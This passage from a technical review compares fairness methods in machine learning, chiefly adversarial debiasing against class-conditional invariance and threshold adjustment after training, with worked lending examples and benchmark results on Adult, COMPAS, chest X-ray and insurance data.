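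| COMPAS: reoffending | 24%, 54% | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| X-rays: edema | 21%, 31% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| X-rays: cardiomegaly | 9%, 16% | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

As the theory predicts, marginal invariance reduced the demographic parity gap, to between 0.01 and 0.05 on every task. On the Dutch census data, where the groups are women and men, the parity gap fell from 0.30 to 0.01, but the equalised odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.31. The model's AUROC for predicting occupation also fell, from 0.90 to 0.71. Class-conditional invariance kept the AUROC at 0.89 but left a parity gap of 0.27.

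After marginal alignment on the Dutch data, the best probe could hardly tell women from men overall (AUROC 0.52), but among people with the same true outcome it reached 0.79, slightly more than the 0.77 for the ordinary model. The damage arises because the encoder has to make women and men with the same kind of job look different to cancel the difference that comes from the base rates. The equalised odds gap under marginal invariance was already 0.27 at the natural base rates of 33% and 63%, so deleting positive cases did not create this problem.

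Communities and Crime is the one dataset where class-conditional invariance did not reduce the gap. Each row is an area, and Parikh and colleagues grouped the areas by whether the Black share of the population was above or below the median. The result is weak evidence either way, because the test set has only 400 rows, with fewer than 80 in one of the strata needed for the comparison, and the gap of 0.28 had a standard deviation of 0.16 across the three seeds.

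Results in the paper's appendices weaken its main claims by showing that the gaps depend on the cut-off. The table uses the cut-off that maximises the true positive rate minus the false positive rate on validation data, about 0.17 for the marginal model on Adult. At the conventional cut-off of 0.5, marginal invariance increased the equalised odds gap only on the Dutch data (from 0.06 to 0.22). On Adult the gap fell from 0.39 to 0.06. Parikh and colleagues explain that, where positive outcomes are rare, the marginal model makes few positive predictions at 0.5, so the rates are all low and therefore close together.

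A table that should break the class-conditional results down by seed also disagrees with the main table. It lists gaps of 0.41 to 0.48 on Adult, where the main table has 0.08, and 0.06 to 0.07 on the Dutch data, slightly worse than ordinary training. The within-outcome probes in those rows also recover group membership much better (around 0.8 on Adult, against 0.55 in the main table), so the rows probably come from a weaker setting that hid it less well. If so, they suggest that the encoder must hide group membership thoroughly within each outcome before the error rates change.

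### When base rates change after training

Base rates may change after a model is deployed. Suppose a recession cuts the repayment rate in group B from 20% to 10%, but repayers still resemble earlier repayers and defaulters still resemble earlier defaulters. The lender's corrected predictor still approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups, so equalised odds still holds. Its approval rate in group B falls from 32% to 26%.

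Unlike class-conditional invariance, marginal invariance depends on a particular mix of positive and negative cases in each group, which changes with the base rate. Parikh and colleagues tested this by training on data with equal base rates and evaluating on data with increasingly different ones. Under marginal invariance, the parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19. Under class-conditional invariance, the equalised odds gap stayed low (0.05 at the start, 0.03 at the end), while the parity gap rose from 0.01 to 0.32.

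The protection holds only if the people within each outcome class stay the same. If the lender starts advertising to a new kind of customer in group B, the group's repayers may have thinner credit histories than before, and the predictor may reject more of them. Lechner and colleagues' earlier result depends on this kind of change, and they doubt that it is ever realistic to assume a fixed population for a representation that many people will reuse.

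### The conflict with calibration

A score is calibrated within groups if, among the people in each group who receive a score of 70%, 70% turn out to have the positive outcome. Class-conditional invariance generally prevents this when base rates differ. By Bayes' rule,

odds of repayment after approval = odds of repayment before × TPR / FPR.

The corrected predictor's true positive rate is four times its false positive rate in both groups, so approval multiplies the odds of repayment by four. In group A the odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, so 80% of approved borrowers repay. In group B they rise from 1:4 to 1:1, so only 50% do. The same reasoning applies to each value of a score. If the score has the same distribution among repayers in both groups, and the same distribution among defaulters, then a given score is equally strong evidence in both. But group B starts with lower odds, so its members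 are less likely to repay than members of group A with the same score. Equalised odds and equal repayment rates at each score are compatible only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

Demographic parity also conflicts with calibration when groups have different base rates. The average of a calibrated score in each group equals that group's base rate, but parity requires the averages to be the same across groups. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves this conflict.

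In the X-ray results for edema, the ordinary model's average predicted risk was correct for women and 1.3 percentage points too low for men. With class-conditional invariance, it was 5.0 points too high for women and 2.3 points too low for men. About 20.5% of the women's images had a positive label, so the model's average prediction for them was about 25.5%. With marginal invariance, the errors grew to 6.9 and 3.2 points. A doctor who read these outputs as probabilities would tend to overestimate the risk for women and underestimate it for men.

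How much this conflict matters depends on how the model is used. If it only flags patients for a second look, the flag's error rates matter more than the exact percentage. Parikh and colleagues also point out that the conflict concerns scores, and that calibrated scores can still lead to decisions with equal error rates. However, when base rates differ, no imperfect predictor can have both equal error rates and approvals that are equally reliable in both groups.

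### Erasing real differences

Class-conditional invariance treats everyone with the same recorded outcome as interchangeable. Suppose 60 of every 100 men with a disease have the severe form, compared with 30 of every 100 women with it, and the recorded outcome is only whether the patient has the disease. A representation that showed severity accurately would differ between sick men and sick women, so the training penalises it. The encoder can avoid the penalty by discarding severity, or by coding 60 of every 100 sick women as severe, half of them wrongly. In the second case, the same code means different things for the two sexes.

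Parikh and colleagues raise this problem with a diagram but do not test it experimentally. It would be easy to miss in practice, because the equalised odds gap depends only on whether the model detects the disease. The gap could be zero even if the representation had lost the information a doctor needs to decide whom to treat first. A sick man and a sick woman with the same symptoms might also receive different representations, which is unequal treatment.

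If only one predictor matters, a milder option is to align its scores and leave the representation alone. On the Dutch data, class-conditional alignment of the scores gave an equalised odds gap of 0.024, compared with 0.028 for aligning the representation, with nearly the same AUROC. But the whole distribution of scores had to match. When Parikh and colleagues penalised only the difference in average scores within each outcome class, the averages became equal, but the equalised odds gap stayed between 0.05 and 0.08, no better than the ordinary model's 0.055.

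### The case for partial removal

Defenders of marginal methods can answer that hardly anyone enforces exact invariance. An ordinary model often encodes the group more strongly than its task requires, and removing some of that excess might help even if removing all group information would do harm. The X-ray experiments support this argument. The table shows the equalised odds gap at three alignment strengths, including the 0.95 reported above.

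| Strength | Edema, marginal | Edema, class-conditional | Cardiomegaly, marginal | Cardiomegaly, class-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| 0.05 | 0.088 | 0.094 | 0.070 | 0.091 |
| 0.50 | 0.019 | 0.042 | 0.010 | 0.022 |
| 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.016 | 0.051 | 0.014 |

At medium strength, marginal alignment did about as well on equalised odds as the strongest class-conditional alignment, and diagnostic AUROC hardly changed. This is probably because the ordinary model exaggerated the difference between the sexes. Pushing the groups together first levelled the error rates and then overshot, as in Zhang and colleagues' synthetic example. When both methods were used at medium strength, marginal alignment had the smaller gap on both tasks, which does not fit well with Parikh and colleagues' conclusion that there is no reason to prefer marginal invariance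 to class-conditional invariance.

The benefit is not reliable, though. On the Adult data, marginal alignment left a larger equalised odds gap than ordinary training at every strength tested. On the Dutch data, it made no difference up to a strength of 0.1 and was harmful at full strength. Finding the right strength requires measuring each group's error rates on validation data with known true outcomes. Anyone who has those outcomes could train for class-conditional invariance instead, where stronger alignment should bring the groups' error rates closer together without overshooting.

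Parikh and colleagues suspect that in much of the earlier literature, adversarial methods improved equalised odds because they only partly hid group membership. They accept weak alignment as legitimate and see a use for marginal alignment where outcomes are unavailable, as in domain adaptation.

Another reason to hide group membership overall is distrust of whoever will use the data. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) defines the "cost of mistrust" as the extra loss from cleaning the data for an untrusted user instead of letting one trusted party balance accuracy and fairness directly. This loss can be zero, but it depends on the data and may be large.

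### When the recorded outcomes are biased

All of this assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct. Suppose that 40 of the 100 borrowers in group B actually repaid, but the lender's records wrongly list 20 of them as defaulters. The corrected predictor still looks fair, since it approves 16 of the 20 recorded repayers and 16 of the 80 recorded defaulters. If it treats the misrecorded borrowers like the other recorded defaulters, it approves only 4 of those 20. It has then approved 20 of the 40 actual repayers in group B, or 50%, against 80% in group A. An adversary that receives the recorded outcome would not detect this gap, because the error is in the records themselves.

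This is the strongest argument for demographic parity, which does not use outcomes. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends it when flawed or biased measurement makes the label untrustworthy. In the example, the true base rates are 50% and 40%, so the lower bound on errors under parity is 0.10, not the 0.30 suggested by the records. Much of the error that parity appears to cause would come from comparing predictions with false records.

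Parity is still only a rough correction. Even here it would require equal approval rates for groups whose repayment rates differ by 10 points, which would be right only if the true rates were equal. Bargh and colleagues at the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security observe that many legal and professional frameworks adopt parity because reliable outcomes are often unavailable. They urge anyone who relies on parity to examine the base rates first. But biased records also distort the measured base rates, so that check needs independent evidence of how the records were made.

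Routine choices in preparing data can have the same effect. In the X-ray experiments, Parikh and colleagues counted uncertain diagnoses as positive and missing ones as negative. If radiologists were more often uncertain about patients of one sex, that rule alone would create a difference in base rates, and class-conditional training would preserve it.

Another problem arises when decisions change the outcomes. If a hospital treats high-risk patients and the treatment works, its records show that they never became seriously ill. Zhao and colleagues cite a finding that fairness adjustments based on such records can lead to adverse outcomes. Their method would then have to align patients by what would have happened without the treatment. The records do not contain this information, and Zhao and colleagues leave the problem to future research.

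## The record on new data: benchmarks and applied studies

Zhang and colleagues' single run on the Adult income data brought the error rates of men and women close together. Two later tests on the same data and groups found the opposite. *Orange Fairness* (Mervič, 2023) demonstrated adversarial debiasing in Orange, a data-analysis program, using code from the AIF360 toolkit. Liu and colleagues compared an adversarial method with their Cauchy-Schwarz penalty. The table gives the differences between men and women in percentage points, with the standard deviation across runs where one exists.

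| | Runs | True positive rates, without adversary | True positive rates, with adversary | False positive rates, without adversary | False positive rates, with adversary | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 6.7 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Mervič | Not stated | 12.7 | 34.3 | 7.5 | 3.7 | Slight fall |
| Liu and colleagues | 10 in the main comparison | 8.4 ± 3.2 | 14.2 ± 8.6 | Not reported | Not reported | −4.1 |

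Mervič reports the true positive difference and the average of the two signed differences, and the false positive figures follow from those.

The starting points are similar, so the disagreement must come from the adversarial training or from luck. Knowing how much these gaps vary when nobody tries to reduce them helps to judge how much of the disagreement could be luck.

### How much an ordinary model's gap varies

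Han and colleagues built the Fair Fairness Benchmark partly because results from different papers were so hard to compare. Reported accuracy on Adult alone differed by 17 percentage points between papers, which they blame on differences in data preparation and in the split between training and test data. Before testing any remedy, they trained ordinary networks on each dataset 10 times, with a new split and random seed each time. These are some of the results, in percentage points:

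| Data and groups | Accuracy | Equalised odds gap | True positive difference | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 85.4 ± 0.3 | 14.2 ± 3.1 | 7.9 ± 2.9 | 16.7 ± 0.7 |
| COMPAS, race | 67.1 ± 1.1 | 29.0 ± 6.7 | 20.1 ± 4.0 | 16.8 ± 3.5 |
| German credit, sex | 75.4 ± 2.0 | 14.5 ± 11.6 | 2.7 ± 1.8 | 7.4 ± 4.4 |
| Newer census data: income, sex | 82.3 ± 0.1 | 3.4 ± 0.6 | 1.8 ± 0.4 | 9.1 ± 0.3 |
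| Newer census data: employment, sex | 81.6 ± 0.1 | 10.8 ± 0.2 | 0.9 ± 0.2 | 0.6 ± 0.2 |

The equalised odds gap appears to be the sum of the two rate differences, since the Adult figure is close to that sum in Zhang and colleagues' untreated model (14.9 points).

Accuracy on Adult hardly changes from run to run, but the equalised odds gap has a standard deviation of 3 points. On COMPAS, the gaps of two ordinary models trained in the same way would typically differ by 7 or 8 points. If a paper compares one model trained with an adversary to one trained without, a 7-point smaller gap on COMPAS is therefore weak evidence that the adversary helped. The gap varies even more on German credit, which has 1,000 people. It is much more stable on the two newer census datasets, which each have well over 100,000 people.

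The 2018 result on Adult had a gap of 1.6 points, about four standard deviations below the average for ordinary models. The comparison is rough, because Zhang and colleagues used a logistic regression and a fixed test set, but the random seed is very unlikely to explain a difference this large.

Even a predictor with exactly equal error rates would show a gap on a finite test set, because researchers report absolute differences, which can't cancel from run to run. With the 590 high-earning women in the 2018 test set, the average measured gap for such a predictor would be about 2 points, nearly all of it from the true positive rates. An average much below that on Adult would be suspicious.

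The employment data show how the choice of measure can hide a problem. Men and women received positive predictions at almost the same rate, and their true positive rates were within a point of each other. But the equalised odds gap was close to 11 points, so the false positive rates must have differed by about 10. Han and colleagues marked this dataset as unsuitable for fairness research because its bias is too small. It is suitable for studying equalised odds, though, because that gap is large and unusually steady.

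### Scattered results in the benchmark

The whole benchmark comprises 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets, including tables of personal records and photographs of faces, and took 14,428 GPU hours. Its main comparison covers three penalties, adversarial debiasing, and the representation adversary of Madras and colleagues. Han and colleagues divided each model's accuracy and fairness measure by the ordinary model's values to plot results from many datasets together.

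In these plots, most methods traced a curve, losing some accuracy as fairness improved. The points for adversarial debiasing were scattered without a pattern, and a higher strength setting did not reliably reduce unfairness. This also makes the method hard to use in practice. Developers using a penalty can raise the setting if the gap is too wide and expect it to narrow, but those using this adversary have to train many models and hope that one of them is good.

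Madras and colleagues' method had the steadiest fairness measurements during training. Han and colleagues don't explain the difference between the two adversarial methods. The reason may be that an adversary given a whole representation has more to learn from than one given a single score. Steadier measurements make the method's fairness more predictable, but they don't by themselves mean that the method was fairer.

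The two fairness measures in these plots, the parity gap and the area between the groups' score distributions, both measure parity rather than equalised odds. Han and colleagues describe the adversary as predicting the group from the predictor's outputs and don't mention the true outcome, so it was presumably trained for parity too. The benchmark is therefore strong evidence that adversarial debiasing is hard to control, but only indirect evidence about error rates. The version for equalised odds is probably no easier to train, because its adversary has a weaker signal to work with, as the earlier calculation from the 2018 counts showed.

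### A comparison with a direct penalty

Liu and colleagues' comparison on Adult, from December 2025, is easy to misread, because they abbreviate their error-rate measure as "EO", which many papers use for equalised odds. Their formula covers only the true positive rates, so it measures equal opportunity. The full results were as follows, in percentage points except for AUROC, which is on a scale from 0 to 100:

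| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Parity gap | True positive difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 85.6 ± 0.3 | 90.8 ± 0.2 | 16.5 ± 0.9 | 8.4 ± 3.2 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.6 ± 1.3 | 83.1 ± 0.8 | 16.3 ± 7.5 | 14.2 ± 8.6 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz penalty | 83.0 ± 0.5 | 90.8 ± 0.4 | 2.1 ± 0.9 | 2.4 ± 1.2 |

The adversary made the model less accurate without making it fairer by either measure. The average parity gap did not change, but its spread grew eightfold. If the figures come from 10 runs, as in the main comparison, the increase in the true positive difference is about twice its standard error. This is modest evidence that the adversary widened the difference, and much stronger evidence that it did not reliably narrow it.

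The comparison by Liu and colleagues is not a fair test of the 2018 method, though. They cite the version by Louppe and colleagues, whose adversary never receives the true outcome, so training against it doesn't specifically push the predictor to equalise true positive rates. They also searched settings unevenly, trying 10 strengths between 0.5 and 3.5 for the adversary and 15 between one millionth and 150 for their own penalty. The 2018 schedule went far higher. Its scale isn't directly comparable with theirs, but a narrow search is a poor way to tune a method widely agreed to be sensitive to its settings. Researchers who propose a new method also have an incentive to tune it more carefully than its rivals.

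The penalty left a smaller true positive difference of 2.4 points, which is close to what a predictor with exactly equal rates would show on a test set like the one from 2018. But the penalised model cannot have satisfied equalised odds, because its parity gap is also tiny and the base rates differ. If it identified half of the high earners of each sex, then with base rates of 31% for men and 11% for women, its accuracy and parity gap imply that it wrongly labelled about 11% of low-earning women as high earners, against 3% of low-earning men. Liu and colleagues' table omits this false positive difference of 8 points. Before any correction, the model mislabelled low-earning men more often than low-earning women.

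Their other experiments suggest that the choice of fairness criterion matters at least as much as the choice between an adversary and a penalty. On Adult, four standard penalties, all aimed at parity, increased the gap in true positive rates between groups from 8 points to between 12 and 20. On the newer census income data, a parity penalty increased the gap from 2.1 to 5.4 points, while a penalty aimed at equalised odds reduced it to 0.6. That reduction could be chance, since the standard deviations were 3.6 points for the ordinary model and 1.3 for the equalised odds penalty, but the increases on Adult are too large to be chance.

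### What the library code does

Many people who use adversarial debiasing rely on a library's version, so the details of the code matter. In version 0.2.3 of AIF360, the adversary receives the true label along with the predictor's score, which does not fit Mervič's description of the implementation as focusing on two measures of parity. The adversary uses the same three inputs as the small one that Zhang and colleagues designed for equalised odds and, like the formula they printed, has no separate weight for the outcome.

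The rest of the training differs more from the 2018 method:

- The adversary's weight stays fixed, at 0.1 by default, instead of growing during training. With the default settings and the standard Adult training set, AIF360's program takes about 12,700 steps. By then the 2018 schedule would have made the weight more than 1,000 times larger than AIF360's.
- The step size also shrinks more slowly. It falls by 4% every 1,000 steps, so at the end it is still about 60% of its starting value.
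- The program calculates the projection separately for each block of the predictor's weights. The published formula treats all the weights as a single list.

The last of these has an odd effect on one block, which contains only the constant that the network adds to everyone's score just before converting it to a probability. For a single number, the accuracy gradient and the adversary's gradient always lie along the same line, so subtracting the projection removes the accuracy gradient completely. The constant, which raises or lowers everyone's chance of a positive prediction, therefore changes only to make the adversary's task harder. Because the program uses Adam, which rescales gradients, the small default weight does not keep these changes small. This departs from the formula, although the network's other weights can compensate and nobody seems to have measured how much it matters.

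Orange's demonstration shows the risk of relying on such a tool's result for a single measure. Mervič compared the rates at which the model labelled women and men as high earners. After debiasing, the difference between the rates shrank from −17.8 percentage points to 0.8, and the ratio rose from 0.28 to 1.07. Together, these figures imply that the model labelled about 25% of men and 7% of women as high earners before debiasing, and roughly 12% of men and 13% of women afterwards.

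By that measure the debiasing was almost perfect, but the sum of the two error-rate differences rose from about 20 points to 38. Estimates based on Adult's base rates suggest that the model originally identified about 58% of high-earning men and 45% of high-earning women. After debiasing, it identified about 34% of the men and 68% of the women. By these estimates, a gap of about 13 points in men's favour became a gap of about 34 points in women's favour.

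Mervič reports this and attributes it to the conflict between fairness criteria and to the implementation's focus on balancing outcomes. These criteria do conflict, but giving the adversary the true outcome is supposed to make the model favour equal error rates. Unless Orange was using a version of AIF360 with a different adversary, the likelier explanation is that the model drifted towards parity, which Zhang and colleagues had warned about, because the program lacks the schedule they used to prevent it. The missing weight for the outcome would also push the model towards parity. A single demonstration can't separate these causes, but it does show that users can't tell from the adversary's inputs which fairness criterion a model will meet.

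### Text classifiers

The most favourable results come from text. Shen, Li and colleagues (2022) tested several adversaries on two tasks in *fairlib*, a software library with 14 methods for reducing bias. One task was to judge the sentiment of tweets written in either African American English or Standard American English, taken from the same source that Elazar and Goldberg used. The other was to infer from a short biography which of 28 professions a person had, with gender as the protected attribute.

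They trained each model with five random seeds and reported a fairness score based on the gap in recall (the true positive rate). The table gives the gap itself, which is 100 minus the score.

| Method | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: recall gap | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: recall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.3% | 38.8 ± 0.4 | 82.3% | 14.9 ± 0.8 |
| Balanced resampling, no adversary | 75.4% | 12.3 ± 0.4 | 83.8% | 9.5 ± 0.9 |
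| One adversary | 75.6% | 10.7 ± 0.6 | 81.7% | 9.3 ± 0.8 |
| Several diverse adversaries | 75.6% | 9.6 ± 0.1 | 81.9% | 9.4 ± 0.5 |
| Diverse adversaries that receive the true outcome | 75.0% | 9.1 ± 0.2 | 81.9% | 11.0 ± 0.6 |

On the tweets, one adversary removed almost three quarters of the gap and the classifier became more accurate. Accuracy can rise when dialect and sentiment are linked more strongly in the training data than in the test data, because a model that stops relying on dialect then makes fewer mistakes. On the biographies, the adversary removed over a third of the gap and accuracy fell by about half a point.

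These results are also far more consistent than those on Adult, with standard deviations below one point, probably in part because of how Shen and colleagues chose their models. They treated accuracy and fairness as two coordinates and picked the settings and stopping point that came closest to 100% on both. On the tweets, the single adversary's distance from that point was √(24.4² + 10.7²) = 26.6, compared with 47.7 for ordinary training. With this procedure, two of the adversarial methods did better than in the papers that introduced them, which Shen and colleagues credit to better tuning and model selection. If they are right, some of the variation in other studies comes from how researchers chose the final model, and developers can avoid it through careful tuning and selection.

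The last two rows come close to isolating the effect of the true outcome, since the last method extends the one above it. Adding the outcome reduced the gap by half a point on the tweets but increased it by 1.7 points on the biographies. Both changes are several times larger than variation between seeds would explain. In theory, an adversary needs the outcome if the aim is equal error rates, so the increase on the biographies is unexpected. With 28 professions, some of which may have few men or few women, the adversary has much less data about each outcome. This may increase the gap by more than using the correct target reduces it.

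Balanced resampling weakens the case for any of these adversaries, because it achieved most of their large improvement over ordinary training without a second network. It resamples the training data so that the groups are balanced within each class. On the biographies, its gap was within a fraction of a point of the best adversary's, and its classifier was the most accurate in the table. On the tweets, it was slightly behind.

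The remaining gaps are around 9 points or more, too large for most people to call equal. Recall also reflects only one of the two error rates. In a two-class task, equal recall in both classes would amount to equalised odds, but Shen and colleagues call their criterion equal opportunity and do not explain how the score combines the classes.

### Insurance pricing

Outside public benchmarks, an adversary has to fit into a company's existing system. Google's team managed this for a time with the production classifier described earlier. Grari and two colleagues, a team in which two of the three worked at the insurer AXA, argue that the standard method does not suit insurance.

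Insurers commonly set a motor premium in stages. A first model predicts claims from facts about the policyholder. Insurers then fit separate models to its errors, producing one risk score from details of the car and another from details of the area. A final model combines the policyholder's facts with the two scores. The obvious way to add an adversary is to give it the final model's prediction and train only the final model against it.

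The two risk scores are already fixed at that stage. If sports cars are more common among men and also have more accidents, the car score mixes information about sex with information about risk. The final model can't separate them. It can only reduce the weight on the whole score, which also discards legitimate information about the car. Grari and colleagues therefore trained the networks that produce the car and area scores together with the final model, so that the adversary's gradient could change what the scores measure.

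They tested both designs on 100,000 private motor policies, predicting whether a policyholder would make a third-party claim, with sex as the protected attribute. They averaged the results over five random splits, each with 80% of the policies for training and 20% for testing. At every level of fairness, the jointly trained models were more accurate than the staged ones. With their most elaborate adversary, the pair of networks described earlier, one sex's rate of positive predictions was 97.5% of the other's.

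That ratio measures demographic parity, so the experiment is evidence about error rates only by analogy. Its design lesson applies to either criterion, because an adversary can correct only the parts of a system that its gradient reaches. A hospital or lender that buys a ready-made risk score and adds adversarial training on top would face the same obstacle.

In Grari and colleagues' illustration of how the two criteria affect premiums, young drivers make more claims than older ones. Under demographic parity, the average price would be the same at every age, so older drivers would pay more than their claims cost and younger drivers less. Equalised odds lets the price follow the true cost of claims. Insurers have a commercial reason to prefer it, because careful customers who are charged too much may leave for a competitor.

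### Why a closed gap can reopen

All of these methods adjust a model until it looks fair on the training data. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* studies how the gap between groups changes on new data. It defines the fairness generalisation error as the expected gap on new data minus the gap on the training data. For equalised odds, it measures the gap by comparing the groups' average scores within each outcome class and adding the two differences.

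Its basic theorem for equalised odds limits this error. In the simplest case the limit is

√(2n × E[1 / (n_min + 2)²] × I),

where n is the number of people in the training data, n_min is the number in the smallest combination of group and outcome, and E denotes an average over possible training samples. The last term, I, is the mutual information between the training data and the finished weights. It is zero if the weights would have been the same whatever the data, and it grows as the model memorises more about particular people.

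Among the 200 borrowers from the first section, the smallest combination of group and outcome is the 20 repayers in group B. Treating that number as fixed, the limit is √400 / 22 = 0.91 times the square root of I. If each of the four combinations had 50 people, the limit would be √400 / 52 = 0.38 times the square root of I, less than half as large with the same number of borrowers. A similar theorem for demographic parity depends on the sizes of the two whole groups. Equalised odds splits each group again by outcome, so it is harder to guarantee with the same data.

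A large network can memorise so much that this limit exceeds the largest possible gap, which makes it uninformative. The paper derives tighter limits from how much a model's losses reveal about which people were in the training data. On COMPAS, these limits followed the measured errors closely, with each point based on 1,050 runs.

The experiments compared ordinary training with several penalties. Every method had a larger gap on new data than on the training data, particularly with few training examples. Some penalties made this difference smaller than in ordinary training, while others made it up to twice as large. The theorem holds for any training procedure, including adversarial ones, though the paper lists no adversarial method among those tested. An adversary trained on the same few people has the same problem.

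More data did not always help. The table shows the percentage-point gap between men's and women's average scores on new COMPAS data for two penalties aimed at parity.

| Penalty | 250 training examples | 2,500 training examples | 250, balanced batches | 2,500, balanced batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in average scores | 5.6 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 0.3 |
| HSIC | 10.1 | 9.8 | 5.9 | 0.8 |

With HSIC and ordinary batches, the gap was the same size whether the model was trained on 250 examples or 2,500. Overfitting should shrink as the data grow, so this gap probably has another cause. HSIC is weaker when one group is small, and the penalty may not have been strong enough. A developer who finds a gap on test data should also measure it on the training data. If both gaps are large, the fairness term is too weak, and collecting more data won't help.

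Equalised odds, unlike parity, can also be met on the training data through memorisation. A network with enough weights can memorise the training outcomes, and a predictor that makes no errors satisfies equalised odds exactly. If the lender's network memorised the outcomes of all 200 borrowers, its true positive rate would be 100% and its false positive rate zero in both groups. Its predictions would tell the adversary nothing about group membership beyond what the true outcome already reveals, so the fairness term would stop affecting the weights. On new borrowers, the network would have to rely on the patterns it had learned, and the original differences of 20 and 10 points could return in full. An adversary trained for parity would still be able to infer group membership from the memorised predictions, because the network would approve 50% of group A and 20% of group B.

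The obvious precaution is to train the adversary on people whose outcomes the predictor has not learned from. That would restore the signal, but it would split the already small number of repayers in group B between training the predictor and training the adversary.

Choosing the model with the smallest measured gap can also make the gap look smaller than it is. Suppose a developer trains 20 models whose true positive rates all differ by 5 points between men and women, and measures each difference on validation data with a standard error of 2.2 points. If the errors were independent, the smallest of the 20 measured differences would average about 0.9 points, though the chosen model's difference on new people would still be about 5. Errors measured on the same validation data are partly shared, so the real effect is usually smaller. But it grows with the number of models tried, and people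 have reason to try many when a method's results are scattered. In a small example of this pattern, the Fairlearn script described earlier stopped training when the parity gap reached 0.0035, and the gap on the test data was 0.033.

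## Adjusting thresholds after training as the rival method

When Hardt and colleagues defined equalised odds in 2016, they also gave a way to achieve it without changing the training. The lender trains an ordinary model, then changes only the cut-offs that turn its scores into decisions.

### One point that both groups can reach

Suppose the lender's model gives each of the 200 borrowers a score, and the original decisions came from applying one cut-off to everyone. The table adds a stricter cut-off and a more lenient one.

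| Cut-off | Group A, repayers approved | Group A, defaulters approved | Group B, repayers approved | Group B, defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 of 50 (40%) | 0 of 50 (0%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 2 of 80 (2.5%) |
| Original | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Lenient | 45 of 50 (90%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |

A group's ROC curve plots its true positive rate against its false positive rate at every cut-off. Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point on this plot. Giving each group its own cut-off can achieve this only where the two curves meet, and no pair of cut-offs in the table gives both groups the same true and false positive rates.

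The solution is to mix two cut-offs at random. For each applicant in group A, the lender tosses a coin to choose between the strict and the original cut-off. This gives the group a true positive rate of 60%, halfway between 40% and 80%, and a false positive rate of 10%, halfway between 0% and 20%. Both rates equal group B's at the original cut-off. In practice, the lender approves the 20 highest scorers in group A, rejects the 50 lowest, and tosses a coin for each of the 30 in between.

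The general procedure has four steps:

1. Compute each group's ROC curve from people whose outcomes are known.
2. Find the region each group can reach. Mixing two cut-offs gives any point on the straight line between them, so the region extends from the curve, with any dents bridged by straight lines, down to the diagonal, where decisions ignore the score.
3. Keep the part that all the groups' regions share.
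4. Choose the point in the shared region where mistakes cost least, and find the cut-off, or the mixture of two, that takes each group there.

In the example, group B's region lies inside group A's, so group B's curve sets the limit. The adjustment changes about 15 of the 200 decisions and lowers accuracy from 82% to 79.5%. This is levelling down again, because the lender approves 10 fewer repayers and 5 fewer defaulters in group A, and nobody in group B gains. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that the method must classify everyone as poorly as it classifies the hardest group, but they consider this an advantage because it creates an incentive to collect better data.

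The lender could achieve equal opportunity without randomising any decisions by keeping the original cut-off for group A and using the lenient one for group B, which gives both groups a true positive rate of 80%. Four more repayers in group B would get loans, but so would 16 more defaulters, and accuracy would fall to 76%.

The method also works without the scores, but less well. Someone who has only the decisions would have to randomly reject about 22% of group A's approved borrowers and randomly approve about 6% of group B's rejected ones. Both groups would then have a true positive rate of 62.5% and a false positive rate of 15.6%, and accuracy would be 76.7%.

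### What equality costs a lender

Hardt and colleagues tested several rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. They assumed that a lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers at a given score do not default. The lender earned 99.3% of the highest possible profit with a single cut-off for everyone, 92.8% with equal opportunity, 80.2% with equalised odds and 69.8% with demographic parity. Equalised odds reduced profit much more than equal opportunity did because the scores predicted default best for white borrowers, and equalised odds prevented the lender from using that extra accuracy.

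They also proved that the adjustment adds little error if the scores are close to the best possible. Let d be the largest difference, at any cut-off and for any combination of group and outcome, between the share of people approved using the model's score and the share approved using the best possible score. The adjusted predictor's error rate is then at most 2√2 × d above that of the best predictor satisfying equalised odds. If d is one percentage point, the difference in error rates is at most about 2.8 points. This limit holds however the other predictor was trained, so adversarial training cannot satisfy equalised odds and beat the adjustment by more than that. But the theorem assumes known error rates for the whole population and access to each person's group.

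### Eleven thousand models

Hundreds of papers have since claimed to improve on threshold adjustment. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that two flaws in the comparisons explain many of these apparent improvements.

Researchers compare methods at different gaps, which can make threshold adjustment look worse than it is. Suppose another method gives the lender 80.5% accuracy with a 10-point gap, measured as the larger of the two rate differences. The adjusted predictor has 79.5% accuracy and no gap, so neither is better on both counts. But a lender willing to accept a 10-point gap can approve the 30 middle scorers in group A with a probability of three quarters instead of one half. This raises the adjusted predictor's accuracy to 80.75%, slightly above the other method's at the same gap. Popular software lacked an efficient way to make such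 partial adjustments, so Cruz and Hardt wrote one.

The other flaw is that the methods start from different models. If the rival uses a stronger type of model, its advantage may have nothing to do with how it pursues fairness. Cruz and Hardt address this with "unprocessing", which takes a model trained for fairness and chooses the group thresholds that maximise its accuracy, ignoring fairness. The result shows how good the model's underlying scores are. They can then apply threshold adjustment to those scores, so that both methods use the same model.

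They trained 11,000 models for 11 tasks from six datasets. For each task they used 20 combinations of a standard model and a fairness method (or none), with 50 random settings of each. They took the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy on validation data and adjusted its cut-offs to a range of gaps. On every task, the adjusted versions were at least as accurate on test data as any other model with the same gap, within the 95% confidence intervals.

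Fairness training may still be useful despite this result. On three of the five main census tasks, the model with the best scores was trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that such methods may benefit from using more computing time, since one of them took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model. They advise adjusting the best scores available, whatever method produced them.

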